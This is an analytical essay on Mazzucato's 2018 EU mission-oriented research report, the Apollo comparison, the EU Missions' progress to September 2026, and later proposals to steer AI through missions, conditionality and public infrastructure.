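# Mazzucato's 2018 report on EU research missions as a template for directing AI

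## The 2018 report and its use of the Apollo programme

Mission-oriented policy chooses a problem and funds many competing ways of solving it. In *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union*, the economist Mariana Mazzucato (2018) advised the European Commission, the EU's executive, to organise part of its research funding around missions, which are specific, measurable public goals with a deadline, each pursued through many projects in several sectors. She took the Apollo programme, which landed the first people on the moon in 1969, as a partial model. The Commission acted on the advice and in 2021 launched five EU Missions within Horizon Europe, its research and innovation programme for 2021 to 2027. She and others have since proposed the same method for artificial intelligence (AI), so that competition between companies and states is not the only thing that determines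 what the technology is for.

Mazzucato is a professor at University College London, where she founded the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose. Her 2013 book *The Entrepreneurial State* is about the public sector's role in radical innovations. Carlos Moedas, then the European Commissioner for Research, Science and Innovation, invited her to draft recommendations for the EU's next multi-year research programme. From December 2017 she discussed the project with national ministers, think tanks, expert groups and Commission departments, and she published the report on 22 February 2018. The report is a short policy argument based on earlier research and case studies, with no new data.

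### Direction as well as rate

Mazzucato starts from the claim that innovation has "not only a rate but also a direction", and that governments can influence the direction. Debates about innovation policy usually concern the rate, or how much innovation an economy produces.

Two months earlier, an expert group advising the European Commission, with Mazzucato among its members, had used nearly the same words in the Commission's *Towards a Mission-Oriented Research and Innovation Policy in the European Union* (2017). The group was worried about weak private investment. In 2015 public bodies in the EU spent about €103 billion on research and development (R&D), against €92 billion in the United States after adjustment for purchasing power. The private sector spent €193 billion in the EU and €268 billion in the United States. The group concluded that subsidies and tax credits, the usual remedies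 when companies underinvest in research, had drawn in little extra private money, and that governments should help to create and shape markets as well as repair them. The figures show a gap in private spending but don't establish that a lack of missions caused it, and the group itself named other likely causes, such as fragmented public research and 28 separate national systems of public purchasing.

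Mazzucato places missions between grand challenges and research projects to give funding agencies a direction they can act on. Grand challenges, such as climate change or the United Nations goal of conserving the oceans, are too broad to act on. Research projects have clear aims, but each alone has little effect on a challenge. Under the ocean goal, the mission might be to cut the plastic entering the sea by 90 per cent and collect more than half of the plastic already there, and the projects might include biodegradable substitutes and autonomous collecting stations. Horizon 2020, the EU programme then running, already had seven "societal challenges", but evaluators still assessed its results project by project.

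Under a mission, the government chooses a problem and leaves the method open, and any organisation willing to take the risk may bid for money. Mazzucato also uses this approach to answer the old complaint that industrial policy means officials picking winners. Mazzucato (2018) called it a "pick the willing" strategy in *Mission Thinking*, an essay from that June, and argued that it leaves particular industries less room to capture the policy.

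### The five criteria and the example of 100 cities

Mazzucato proposed five criteria for choosing missions and applied them to three examples: carbon-neutral cities, a plastic-free ocean and reducing the burden of dementia. She meant the examples only for teaching and did not claim they were technically complete. "100 carbon neutral cities by 2030" lasted the longest, since climate-neutral cities later became one of the five EU Missions.

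Mazzucato writes that a mission should be bold and inspirational, with wide societal relevance. It has to affect or inspire a significant part of the European population, not just the people of one member state, though relevance does not necessarily mean popularity. A mission on cities easily meets this criterion. She expected 80 per cent of Europeans to live in cities by 2030 and estimated that 100 carbon-neutral cities could bring cleaner air to about 40 per cent of urban citizens.

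A mission should also be targeted, measurable and time-bound. The target can be binary, as with a return trip to the moon, or a quantity, such as a percentage cut in emissions against a baseline. One hundred cities at net zero by 2030 seems to be a binary target, with milestones that vary by a city's size and economy. But Mazzucato does not define which emissions a city must count, so two honest auditors could disagree about whether a city has reached net zero. One of her sample projects, a carbon-neutral food industry that links the city to farming, suggests including emissions from beyond the city limits, but a mayor might prefer to exclude them.

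Under the third criterion, research and innovation must be ambitious but realistic, which means high-risk but feasible, at least in theory, within the time allowed. Mazzucato links this to additionality, meaning activity that would not have happened without public support. A goal that is too easy adds nothing, while one that is plainly impossible discourages the people who would have to work on it. For the cities, she lists basic research on building materials that absorb carbon, applied research on urban transport and freight, and social innovations such as a citizen "carbon-ID" for use in the property market and in daily purchases. She doesn't estimate whether these measures could bring a city to net zero in twelve years, so the example shows that the goal is ambitious but not that it is realistic.

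Mazzucato argues that missions should cut across sectors, disciplines (including the social sciences and humanities) and kinds of actor (including charities and civil society groups). She also wants missions to draw companies into investments they would otherwise avoid. A mission to create carbon-neutral cities, for example, would need engineers, planners, social workers, data analysts and economists, and would involve the construction, energy, property, transport and food sectors.

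Finally, a mission must be open to multiple bottom-up solutions, and no single technology or path of development should be able to achieve it. Some attempts will fail. In the cities example, the projects include renewable energy in homes, incentives for electric transport and materials for efficient buildings. These projects complement each other more than they compete, because a city that cleans up its buildings but fails on transport still misses net zero. Protection against failed attempts therefore depends on having several attempts at each part of the problem, and the example does not develop this point.

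### Running a mission

Mazzucato also wanted the EU to manage missions differently from the rest of its research programme. Officials would manage projects together as a portfolio, so that some could fail while the mission advanced. Evaluators would consider a proposal's fit with the portfolio as carefully as its own excellence. Funding would come through several instruments, including grants, prizes and public purchasing, and applicants would propose how to reach the goal.

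The system depends on intermediate milestones. Officials would publish real-time data on progress and release funds on a "stage-gate" principle, under which a project receives its next portion of money only after it reaches a milestone. They could also move money away from projects that contribute nothing, raise a mission's budget if more money might make it succeed, redefine a badly framed mission, or end one whose objective was no longer achievable.

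All of this requires public servants who understand the technology well enough to judge it. Mazzucato points to organisations such as DARPA, the US defence research agency, and Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency. She credits agencies of this kind with accepting risk and bringing scientists into government for limited periods, among other habits. She regrets that public bodies increasingly outsource such knowledge to consultants and outside evaluators. Officials need it to judge whether a project is merely slow or has failed and should be stopped.

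Citizens would help both to choose missions and to carry them out. Politicians make the final choice, but Mazzucato calls meaningful public participation in the selection a prerequisite, partly to prevent missions from being chosen to suit vested interests or passing fashions. Afterwards, citizens' groups would join projects and individuals might help directly, for example by clearing plastic from beaches or supplying monitoring data. Mazzucato does not say who would consult whom, or what happens when the public and the politicians want different missions.

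Mazzucato insists that it must be possible to say definitively whether a mission has succeeded, but she also writes that a mission that misses its objective might still count as a success, at least to an extent, if it produces economic benefits well beyond its own field. She expects conventional cost-benefit analysis to stop most bold missions at the outset, because it cannot account for such spillovers in advance. The case for missions therefore relies on the belief that they produce large, unplanned benefits, and her leading example is Apollo.

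### What Mazzucato takes from Apollo

President John F. Kennedy announced in May 1961 that the United States should land a man on the moon and bring him back safely before the decade was out. Mazzucato draws several lessons from the Apollo programme. Its objective was clear and had a deadline. It required innovation well beyond aerospace, in fields such as food, medicine, materials, electronics and computing. Teams solved problems from the bottom up, and many sub-projects failed. The programme also produced spin-offs, including, she says, the integrated circuit. She argues that these would have arisen even if Neil Armstrong had never set foot on the moon, and she considers the process of innovation as important as the landing.

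Mazzucato also limits the comparison with Apollo, describing going to the moon as "mainly a technical feat" that also had a geopolitical purpose, as a response to the Soviet Union's early lead in space. She writes that a space agency may properly pursue a purely technological goal, but an EU mission needs a clearer link to society. Her example is using satellites to reduce deaths among migrants crossing the Mediterranean, which would require space engineers to work with shipping, security and immigration services.

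This caution draws on *The Moon and the Ghetto* by the economist Richard Nelson, who was an external member of the Commission's expert group. Nelson asked why a country that could put a man on the moon remained so disorganised in dealing with poverty, illiteracy and slums. By Mazzucato's account, he held politics partly to blame but thought the deeper trouble was that science and technology alone could not solve such problems. People disagree about the causes of poverty and what a remedy should look like, whereas everyone at NASA, the US space agency, agreed on what counted as a landing.

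Mazzucato answers that a well-designed mission can combine sociology, politics, economics and technology to address the problem. Apollo cannot support this claim, since it faced no such difficulty. The better support in her report is the *Energiewende*, Germany's shift to renewable energy, which aimed to close all nuclear power stations by 2022. Decades of campaigning by citizens had built public support before the government made its decision, which followed the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. The case suggests that a social mission needs public agreement before it starts, and a funding programme cannot easily create that agreement.

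### What Apollo cost

Mazzucato's account of Apollo leaves out its cost. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts spending on the programme at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The related Gemini flights and robotic probes bring the total to $338 billion. NASA's budget, of which Apollo was the largest part, rose from 0.9 per cent of federal spending in 1961 to a peak of 4.4 per cent in 1966. At the programme's height, NASA and its contractors employed more than 400,000 people.

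A clear goal did not replace a large budget in either Apollo or Artemis, NASA's current programme to return astronauts to the moon. Kennedy asked his advisers in April 1961 for a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win", and he warned Congress the next month of "very heavy costs". In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) argues that the early surge of money, a tenfold rise within a few years to about $42 billion a year in today's prices, let NASA work through its engineering problems quickly. Artemis also has a clear destination, but it has received about $6 billion a year on average since 2017, and its first landing is due only in 2028.

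Political support for Apollo also ended with the space race. After six landings, NASA's 1973 budget proposal stated that Apollo had accomplished its objectives and needed no further funds. Climate change and disease have no comparable end point, so a mission against them has to keep political support for longer.

### Did Apollo enrich the wider economy?

In *Moonshot*, Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley (2025) tested the belief that the space race raised American growth and found "only modest economic effects". Simply comparing places that won NASA contracts with places that did not would be misleading, because NASA sought out the most capable firms, which might have grown anyway.

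Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, an earlier draft of the same study, explain their way round the problem. They used declassified CIA assessments of Soviet space technology to define what spaceflight required, independently of NASA's own choices. They then searched older American patents for similar language. This told them which industries in which counties already had relevant skills before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Their data cover 86 urban counties and 19 manufacturing industries from 1947 to 1992. In simplified form, they estimated:

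$$Y_{ijt} = \beta_1\,(H_{ij} \times S_j \times R_t) + \beta_2\,(H_{ij} \times S_j \times P_t) + \text{controls}$$

*Y* is an outcome such as employment in county *i*, industry *j* and year *t*. *H* equals 1 for well-prepared counties, meaning those whose early patents were closer than the median to the Soviet technology. *S* equals 1 for the two space industries, transport equipment and electronics. *R* equals 1 during the space race (1959 to 1972), and *P* equals 1 from 1973 to 1992. β₁ captures the extra growth of space industries in well-prepared counties during the race, and β₂ captures it afterwards. The effect should fade as spending fell if NASA's contracts worked mainly as government purchases, but grow if they created knowledge that spread slowly.

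The favoured industries expanded by roughly 35 to 50 per cent relative to the others, Kantor said in *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the published article. Other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. Firms hired more people and produced more without becoming much more productive, and the effects were not much larger around 1990 than in the 1960s. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to local output. Florida State University (2026), Kantor's employer, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The 2023 draft had put the local output estimate at $1.60, so the exact number deserves some caution, but neither version found a productivity gain.

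The study also qualifies the picture of Apollo as an effort of many sectors, since transport equipment and electronics received nearly 90 per cent of NASA's spending on manufacturing contractors. These were prime contracts, however, and some of the money presumably went on to suppliers in other sectors. Kantor attributes the weak spillovers to the programme speeding up and combining existing ideas more than it produced new knowledge. Whalley advises judging a mission by the value of completing it.

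Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) provide serious evidence on the other side in *The Returns to Government R&D*. They examined large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies since 1947, excluding changes that responded to the business cycle, and tracked national productivity afterwards. When new non-defence funding raised the government's accumulated stock of R&D by 1 per cent, business productivity rose by about 0.2 per cent after 8 to 15 years. They estimated the return on this research at 140 to 210 per cent. Changes in NASA's budget alone led to a similar gain, with a longer delay.

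The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kantor and Whalley compare some industries and counties with others, so a benefit that reached all of them equally would not show up. They also leave out NASA's own research centres, the universities it funded and everything outside manufacturing. Fieldhouse and Mertens can detect such benefits, but Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that they have few data points, because they observe only one country over about seventy years. They also study NASA's whole budget, including basic science, so they cannot attribute the gain to the moon landing. Together, the studies are good evidence for funding public research, but they give rather little reason to expect an engineering race to make everyone else richer. Spillovers therefore can't be relied on to justify a mission that misses its target.

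### Where AI appears

AI has a small part in the 2018 report. Mazzucato recommends using AI and big data to build up-to-date measures of a mission's progress, and lists AI beside nutrition and transport as a field that could contribute to health. In the plastic-free ocean example, a deep-learning system sorts waste by recognising images, and AI is one of the sectors she expects to take part. In the dementia example, AI helps patients live independently and contributes to early detection. She notes in a footnote that the British government had made "AI and the Data Economy" one of four challenges in its industrial strategy, which still had to be translated into missions.

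Mazzucato does not propose a mission for AI itself in the report. She comes closest to a mission about a technology when she discusses quantum computing, which she thought could have strong social impact if its sponsors framed it around a use such as cyber security or new health services. By that reasoning, "lead the world in AI" would fail as a mission because it names a technology but no public problem. A target with a deadline for earlier dementia diagnosis could qualify, with AI as one of several ways to reach it.

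## The EU Missions from 2018 to 2026

In June 2019 Mazzucato finished a second report for the Commission, *Governing Missions in the European Union* (Mazzucato, 2019), on how to run missions once the EU had chosen them. The report covers how citizens should take part, what skills and tools public bodies would need, and how public money could attract money from elsewhere. Mazzucato proposed that citizens help choose missions and carry them out, and that they join researchers and companies when officials judged proposals and reviewed progress. She wrote that this openness "cannot be left to the goodwill of politicians".

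She also wanted governments to favour work towards a goal without favouring any one company, sector or technology. That would take public purchasing, regulation, education and labour-market policy as well as research grants. Much of what later went wrong resulted from the EU's decision to place its missions inside a research programme, which can pay for experiments and demonstrations but has little control over those other policies.

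### What the EU adopted and what it weakened

The regulation that established Horizon Europe in April 2021 adopted much of Mazzucato's language. Missions had to be bold and inspirational, with wide relevance, and official plans had to set out each mission's budget, targets, indicators and milestones. The regulation also applied a kind of stage gate to the missions as a whole. The Commission had to assess them by the end of 2023, and any activity after that year depended on the result, according to its answers in EUbusiness' *EU Missions in Horizon Europe* (2023).

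Expert panels called Mission Boards spent about a year developing the goals, with some input from citizen panels, and the Commission launched the five missions in September 2021. A second set of boards advised on carrying them out. The European Commission's *EU Missions two years on* (2023) puts the missions' funding at €1.8 billion in the work programmes for 2021 to 2024, or 10 per cent of the 2021–23 budget for Pillar II, the part of Horizon Europe that deals with global challenges and industry. That averages about €360 million per mission, around a hundredth of what NASA received in a single year at the height of Apollo.

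The missions departed furthest from Mazzucato's advice in their goals. She had wanted it to be possible to say definitively whether a mission had succeeded. But the adaptation mission's goal was to *support* at least 150 regions in becoming resilient to climate change, and the soil mission's was to create 100 "living labs and lighthouses", sites such as farms where people test ways of restoring soil. The oceans mission's headline goal had no number, although Mazzucato's teaching example had been a 90 per cent cut in the plastic entering the sea. Only the cities and cancer missions had headline goals that combined a number with a change in the world. The cancer mission's was to "improve the lives" of more than 3 million people, but nobody had defined what counted as an improvement.

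At least for soil, the Commission could have set a better goal by promising to reduce the share of EU soils that are unhealthy, which it estimates at about 60 per cent. In March 2023 it launched a public dashboard that tracks soil health with 19 indicators. Officials who run a research fund have an obvious reason to avoid such a promise, because they can open test sites but can't decide how Europe's farmers treat their land.

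### Results against the 2030 goals

In 2023, the Commission promised to publish a new report on the missions in 2025. Its mid-term assessment, which appears in InfoEUROPA's *Avances e impacto de las misiones de la UE* (2026), is dated 14 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU climate resilience targets surpassed as Horizon Missions eye 2030 ambitions* (2026) reported the Commission's main figures the same day.

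| Mission | Goal for 2030 | Position in September 2026 | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate adaptation | Support at least 150 regions and communities in becoming resilient | 292 regional and local authorities have implemented adaptation measures | Count of activity |
| Cities | 100 climate-neutral cities | 107 cities have signed Climate City Contracts, with a projected 76% cut in emissions by 2030 | Count of plans, and a forecast |
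| Soil | 100 living labs and lighthouses | 45 living labs at more than 500 sites | Count of facilities |
| Cancer | Improve the lives of more than 3 million people | 2.3 million people by 2030 from current work | Forecast |
| Oceans and waters | Restore oceans and waters | 121 solutions tested at 349 sites | Count of activity |

None of these figures measures an outcome, such as tonnes of carbon avoided or hectares of soil restored. This is partly because the deadline is four years away and research takes years to be put into practice. The activity counts are still useful, because a mission with no test sites would fail.

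The adaptation figure comes closest to measuring an outcome, because it counts authorities that have put measures in place. The Council of the European Union's *Update on the Progress of the EU Missions* (2025), a breakdown the Commission gave environment ministers in December 2025, reports that the mission had helped more than 50 authorities to assess their climate risks, over 150 to draw up plans and more than 100 to test and deploy solutions. Nine months later the Commission counted 292 authorities with measures in place, so either the work sped up a great deal or the later count used a broader definition. The European Commission's *EU Mission on Adaptation to Climate Change publishes its 2025/26 Activity Report* (2026) puts participation, a wider measure, at more than 400 authorities. The goal sets no threshold for deciding how many of them are now resilient.

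The cancer forecast has a similar weakness. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) gave no number of people helped, because the mission was still building its monitoring system and had trouble defining an improved life when cancer may return after treatment. The mission's projects also do very different things for people. Twenty clinical trials involve over 3,000 patients with difficult-to-treat cancers, while an awareness roadshow in Lithuania, Poland and Romania drew 16,804 visitors. The 2.3 million means little without a rule for which of these people count. The mission may do more good through policy. It helped involve health experts early in the EU's updated screening advice, which added prostate, lung and gastric cancer. But the mission developed that work alongside the EU's separate cancer plan, so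 the result isn't due to the mission alone.

Progress is easiest to track in the soil mission, which had set up its first 25 living labs by the end of 2024 and had 45 by September 2026. The Commission expects another 60 to 70 sites to open by 2028. If those sites are full living labs, the mission will reach its target early. In the oceans mission, the Digital Twin Ocean, a computer model of the sea, is behind schedule. The Commission wrote in 2023 that it would be operational in 2024. People can now use its core infrastructure, but full operation is due by 2030.

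### From climate-neutral cities to city plans

The cities mission grew out of Mazzucato's 2018 example of 100 cities at net zero by 2030, and at first it kept her target. The European Commission's official missions page, *EU Missions in Horizon Europe*, still gives the goal as "Deliver 100 climate-neutral and smart cities by 2030". But when the number of approved cities reached 103, the Commission's *EU Cities Mission marks milestone* (2025) worded the goal differently, announcing that the mission had passed its target of "supporting 100 cities in their plans" to become climate neutral.

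Earning a label for a Climate City Contract is far easier than becoming climate neutral, which was the original standard. NetZeroCities' *Four Mission Cities receive the EU Mission Label in Torino* (2026) describes the contract as a strategic document that a city writes with residents and local organisations, containing commitments, an action plan and an investment strategy. Experts from the Commission and the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, assess the contract, and a city that passes receives the label. Ten cities had the label in October 2023, and 107 had it by May 2026. As of November 2024 the Commission had not designated any city as climate neutral, and the September 2026 figures do not include one either.

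The projected 76 per cent cut also falls short of net zero. Cities could still reach it by removing or offsetting the remaining 24 per cent, but the projection assumes that they carry out their plans in full and on time. A cut of that size would still be a remarkable achievement, though it is harder to know how much of it the mission would have caused. Some 377 cities expressed interest and the Commission selected 112, so a natural test would compare the selected cities with the other 265, allowing for the likelihood that the Commission chose the keenest and best prepared.

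Lack of funding is the main reason to doubt the projection. The Commission told ministers in December 2025 that the cities needed €650 billion to implement their plans. Nine months later it counted just over €13 billion of investment that was supported or in development, about 2 per cent of that amount. The EIB has set aside €2 billion for loans to labelled cities, and the mission's pilot grants to 53 cities were between €0.5 million and €1.5 million each.

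Cities also lack the powers they would need. NetZeroCities' *EU Cities Mission Conference 2026 Action Brief* (2026), from the consortium that supports the participating cities, describes them as responsible for delivery without matching control over taxes, spending and regulation. It calls the alignment between city, regional and national policy structurally weak in most member states. Kennedy could ask Congress to pay for the moon landing, and NASA could then hire the contractors. The Commission, by contrast, set a goal for cities that depended on national budgets and laws, over which it had no authority. Better project management would not have fixed this, because the method was applied at a level of government that could not carry out the goal.

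### What the official assessments found

The Commission's 2023 review, the stage gate set by the regulation, came first. It combined self-assessments by each mission with an external contractor's study, which consulted stakeholders. The self-assessments covered criteria including the realism of the goal, added value, budget, citizen involvement and progress. The Commission concluded that the missions "appear to be on track to achieve their 2030 targets". It proposed raising their share of the Pillar II budget to 11 per cent until 2027 and adding a sixth mission on the New European Bauhaus, an initiative for sustainable and attractive places to live.

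The same review lists serious problems. Many stakeholders found the missions' governance cumbersome, complex and opaque. The missions had attracted relatively little money from outside Horizon Europe and involved few private companies, and officials had not fully explored public purchasing, one of Mazzucato's main tools. The missions also had no coherent monitoring system and no forum for discussing a lack of progress. It is hard to see how the Commission could tell that they were on track without consistent monitoring. After less than two years of work there was little to measure, so the review came too early to stop any mission. A later review with independent figures would have been a better test of Mazzucato's idea.

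Two years later, the European Commission acknowledged in the interim evaluation that it had still not finalised a framework for monitoring and evaluating the missions, although the regulation required indicators and milestones. The Commission relied on figures from the missions' own secretariats for much of its evidence. The lists of participating regions and soil labs were unpublished at the time, so those counts were hard for outsiders to check. This was a failure of execution, because Mazzucato had asked for public, real-time data from the beginning and nothing in her method prevented the Commission from providing it.

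The evaluation did find that citizens or end users helped to design the research in 67 per cent of mission projects, compared with 49 per cent across Horizon Europe. The projects had produced 33 peer-reviewed papers, 87 new products, processes or methods, and one intellectual property right. Of the 1,663 stakeholders who answered a Commission consultation, 30 per cent thought missions were more effective than ordinary collaborative research. Only 20 per cent were satisfied with the missions' progress and 12 per cent were dissatisfied, which suggests that most had no strong view. These are opinions, many probably from organisations that apply for the funding, so they can't establish whether missions work better.

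In January 2024, an expert group that helped the Commission monitor the missions reported that countries had taken them up faster and more deeply where the goals already matched national strategies. This fits the lesson of Germany's energy transition, in which public agreement came before the government's decision. It also raises a problem of additionality, because if missions advance fastest where governments already planned to pursue the same goals, some of their apparent success would have happened anyway.

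### Ehler's charge and the Commission's defence

Christian Ehler, a German member of the European Parliament who sits on its industry and research committee, rejected the 2023 review. In *Horizon Europe's missions need a rethink*, he wrote that the missions had "fallen well short of expectations". They were supposed to give science, industry and civil society room to find unexpected solutions together, but in his view they had mostly produced complicated management structures that baffled even experienced researchers. He argued that the implementation plan for the cities mission, which set out ten solutions, left no space for new ones. If he is right, the plan broke Mazzucato's rule that a mission should leave the method open.

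Ehler wanted the EU to cut Horizon Europe's funding for the existing missions and make them look for money elsewhere. He thought a mission that could attract none should count as a failure. For the proposed Bauhaus mission, he recommended one bold objective and broad, open calls for research, modeled on the European Research Council, which funds the best proposals researchers bring to it.

The Commission had defended the missions before Ehler wrote, in answers that EUbusiness published on the day of the review. It argued that the goals were for 2030, the instrument was new, and targets as bold as restoring the oceans would take time. In the review, it also credited the missions with bringing departments and levels of government together, which it considered useful in itself, and argued that work across so many of them needed strong governance.

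Ehler's argument about money is the more convincing one, since the Commission's own review confirmed that little had come from outside. His complaint about bureaucracy is also fair, but Mazzucato's method may be part of the cause. She wanted missions to cross sectors, disciplines and kinds of organisation, and every extra participant needs some way to agree with the others. His remedy is less convincing. Open calls suit the search for new ideas, but a city that wants to replace its heating systems mostly needs investment and permission. The European Research Council also has no common goal, so copying it would give up the portfolio and direction that distinguish a mission from ordinary research funding.

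### The economists' case against missions

Some economists think that better management would not make the approach work. The fullest statement of this view is *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024), a collection edited by Magnus Henrekson, Christian Sandström and Mikael Stenkula. Its contributors argue that social problems lack the clear end point of a moon landing, and that governments don't have the information to steer innovation towards solving them, because it is scattered among companies and their customers. They add that politicians and agencies have their own interests, and that large programmes attract companies that are good at winning subsidies. They also argue that supporters of missions tend to overlook opportunity cost, meaning what the same money and people would have achieved elsewhere.

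Mazzucato's design addresses several of these points. A government that chooses only the problem needs less information than one that chooses the technology, and stage gates limit waste. But these safeguards work only if officials apply them to their own programmes.

The record of the EU Missions supports the economists most strongly on incentives. The Commission set the goals, collected most of the data, judged the progress and proposed the next budget. It declared the cities mission a success against a weaker version of the goal, and it judged all five missions to be on track before it could monitor them properly. An independent body with the power to define and measure success would reduce this problem and is compatible with the mission method. There is less sign of capture by industry. Companies have shown so little interest that the Commission has worried about how to attract them, although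 bigger budgets might change that.

Neither side has much evidence on opportunity cost. The money would otherwise have gone to ordinary collaborative research, so a fair test would compare the results of similar projects funded each way. The interim evaluation's counts of papers and prototypes don't provide that comparison.

### The missions after 2027

The next budget period begins in 2028, two years before the missions' deadline. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a new Horizon Europe programme for 2028 to 2034 with a budget of €175 billion, about twice the current one. The European Court of Auditors' *Opinion 02/2026* (2026) lists the EU Missions as one of three items under the heading "Society", beside global societal challenges and a New European Bauhaus Facility. The Commission had proposed the Bauhaus as a sixth mission in 2023, but the plans now include it as a funding facility.

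The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending independently of the Commission, did not assess how the five missions had performed, but its criticism of the wider proposal also applies to them. Most of the proposed indicators for research measure outputs, such as the number of companies supported, and the Court considered these insufficient for judging performance. If the EU adopts them unchanged, it will still be measuring outputs at the 2030 deadline.

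The Commission also listed possible "moonshots", flagship projects in fields that include AI and fusion power. One is for Europe to be the first to put fusion electricity on the grid, by 2034. The auditors replied that this contradicts their findings about ITER, the international experimental fusion reactor project, which is now due to end in 2059, 17 years later than previously planned. A fusion moonshot would be easier to measure than the cancer mission, because it is easy to check whether fusion power has reached the grid, but a deadline this optimistic fails Mazzucato's test of realism.

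A larger change may come from outside the research programme. The Commission wants to cut the number of EU spending programmes from 52 to 16 and channel much of the money through a single plan for each member state. *Missions* (2026), by the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, warns that this could return control of EU funds to national governments. That could help or hurt the missions. National governments have the money and legal powers that the cities have lacked, and the Commission has asked them to redirect funds to the missions, but a government that doesn't share a mission's goal could leave it out of its plan.

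## Proposals to direct AI through missions

### Mazzucato's proposals from 2022 to 2026

In the 2018 report, AI was a tool for missions on other subjects. Mazzucato later proposed ways to direct AI itself. These proposals rely less on missions in the strict sense than on market-shaping, the use of public investment, purchasing and rules to influence what markets produce.

She set out the approach in a 2022 working paper with Marietje Schaake, Seb Krier and Josh Entsminger, *Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest*. They argued that countries were competing to lead in AI by supporting the technology in general, and that governments should focus more on what it is for. They also argued that the public should have a say because the US government has paid for AI research and infrastructure since the 1950s, and large technology companies still profit from that spending. They wanted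 a global policy agenda that would steer both states and companies towards public-interest uses, instead of a contest for national leadership. Their recommendations were limited and mostly concerned how policymakers should frame the problem.

In *AI in the Common Interest*, published at the end of 2022, Gabriela Ramos, then a senior UNESCO official, and Mazzucato called for an "ethical by design" AI mission. One of their main instruments was conditionality, or attaching public-interest obligations to public money given to companies. Conditions would let the public share in the rewards of investments whose risks it had carried, and would make it harder for companies to take over the agenda of joint projects. Ramos and Mazzucato also wanted large technology companies to be more open, and governments to have the capacity to build sensitive systems without depending on private suppliers.

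The "ethical by design" proposal is called a mission, but it does not qualify as one under Mazzucato's five criteria. It describes how companies should build AI and sets no numerical target or deadline, so nobody could tell whether it had succeeded. It is closer to a regulatory standard backed by public money.

In 2024, after the EU had finalised its AI Act, Mazzucato and Fausto Gernone argued in *Governments Must Shape AI's Future* that regulation was necessary but not enough. They feared that AI would follow social media, where large companies act as intermediaries and profit at other people's expense. They wanted governments to restrict companies and also to help design AI systems and shape the markets for them.

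Mazzucato became more specific in *Resisting digital feudalism*, written in February 2025, when governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. She wrote that the issue was whether Europe could pioneer an approach with public value at its centre, not whether it could compete in an "AI arms race". She pointed out that even a free AI model needs computers to run on, which makes its users dependent on cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. She wanted governments to make these companies disclose how their algorithms direct people's attention. She also recommended EuroStack, an initiative to give Europe its own cloud computing, advanced chips, AI and data, and to run them as public goods.

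Four days later, she and the economist Tommaso Valletti applied the same thinking to Britain in *Governing AI for the Public Interest*. The British government had just announced a plan to increase public computing power twentyfold by 2030, along with £14 billion in commitments from technology companies. Mazzucato and Valletti wrote that AI should be "a public good, not a corporate tollbooth", and wanted public AI infrastructure that covered the whole supply chain, from chips to software. It would connect and organise existing assets without necessarily replacing those of the large technology companies.

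Public computing capacity gives governments a practical way to influence the direction of AI, because they can offer computer time to people working on public problems. But EuroStack starts from a list of technologies rather than from a problem, as a mission is supposed to. Building an independent European supply of chips and models also seems to keep Europe in the race that Mazzucato wants it to leave, though under public control.

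Mazzucato's 2026 work focuses more on public returns from investment than on AI. The synopsis of *The Common Good Economy* (2026) mentions water, public purchasing and finance, but not AI. An extract on clean energy, *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it*, criticises the US government for funding an industry on terms that gave the government nothing back. In an interview with Dugmore (2026), *Mariana Mazzucato, rockstar economist*, she said that the Trump administration had used "bits" of her 2013 book when it took a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel, but had ignored her argument that taxpayers must share the rewards as well as the risks. A public shareholding can bring in money, but governments would need other instruments to change what a company makes.

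### AI directionism

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank, has developed the most detailed version of the idea. *Artificial intelligence for public value creation* (Jung and Desikan, 2023), published before Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, called for a "mission-driven industrial strategy for AI". Elected politicians and citizens' assemblies would decide what society wants from AI, and the government would use subsidies, taxes and public infrastructure to encourage those uses. One suggestion was a publicly run data service, "a BBC for data", on which companies could build useful products. The proposal's other two pillars were supervision of AI's risks and a competition policy to stop a few companies from dominating the market.

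Jung (2025), in *The new politics of AI*, called the approach "directionism". He contrasted it with "accelerationism", which aims to make AI cheaper and more widely used, and "safety-ism", which aims to avoid clearly defined risks. He drew a warning from the history of the car. Many Western cities were rebuilt around it from the 1920s, and planners recognised the social harms only decades later, when the roads and suburbs had already been built.

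Jung does not want governments to steer everything. He would leave customer service software to ordinary sector rules and use missions where companies neglect something valuable, such as preventing illness. With AI companions, where nobody yet knows which direction would be good, he would slow adoption, test the technology under close monitoring and adjust. This limit on missions is sensible because a mission needs a goal that people can agree on before the work starts.

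By April 2026 the approach had four policy areas, which Powell and Jung (2026), in *Acceleration is not a strategy*, set out for European governments:

- **Steering AI towards the most valuable uses.** Governments would place AI engineers in schools, hospitals and local councils to find out where the technology helps. They would pay suppliers for outcomes, such as fewer hospital admissions, in place of software licences. They would also create markets through regulation.
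- **Preparing sectors to use AI.** This means fixing practical obstacles in each sector and setting standards that make clear who is liable when AI causes harm.
- **Rebalancing power.** Authorities would enforce competition law against dominant companies, and governments would invest in alternatives to the largest models, such as open-source AI and small models that run on local devices.
- **Sharing the gains.** Tax and subsidy schemes would reward companies for making workers more productive instead of replacing them. Public AI funds would take stakes in companies and pass some of the returns to citizens, for instance as dividends.

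Powell and Jung complain that governments still judge their AI policies mainly by investment and the sector's growth. Mazzucato makes the same complaint about Britain's Labour government, telling Dugmore that growth is the result of a mission, not the mission itself. But Powell and Jung are more willing than she is to accept the AI race. They think European governments are right to speed up AI, since a country that falls behind has little influence over the technology. Where Europe cannot compete at the frontier, they see merit in waiting to see which innovations prove valuable and then producing them more cheaply.

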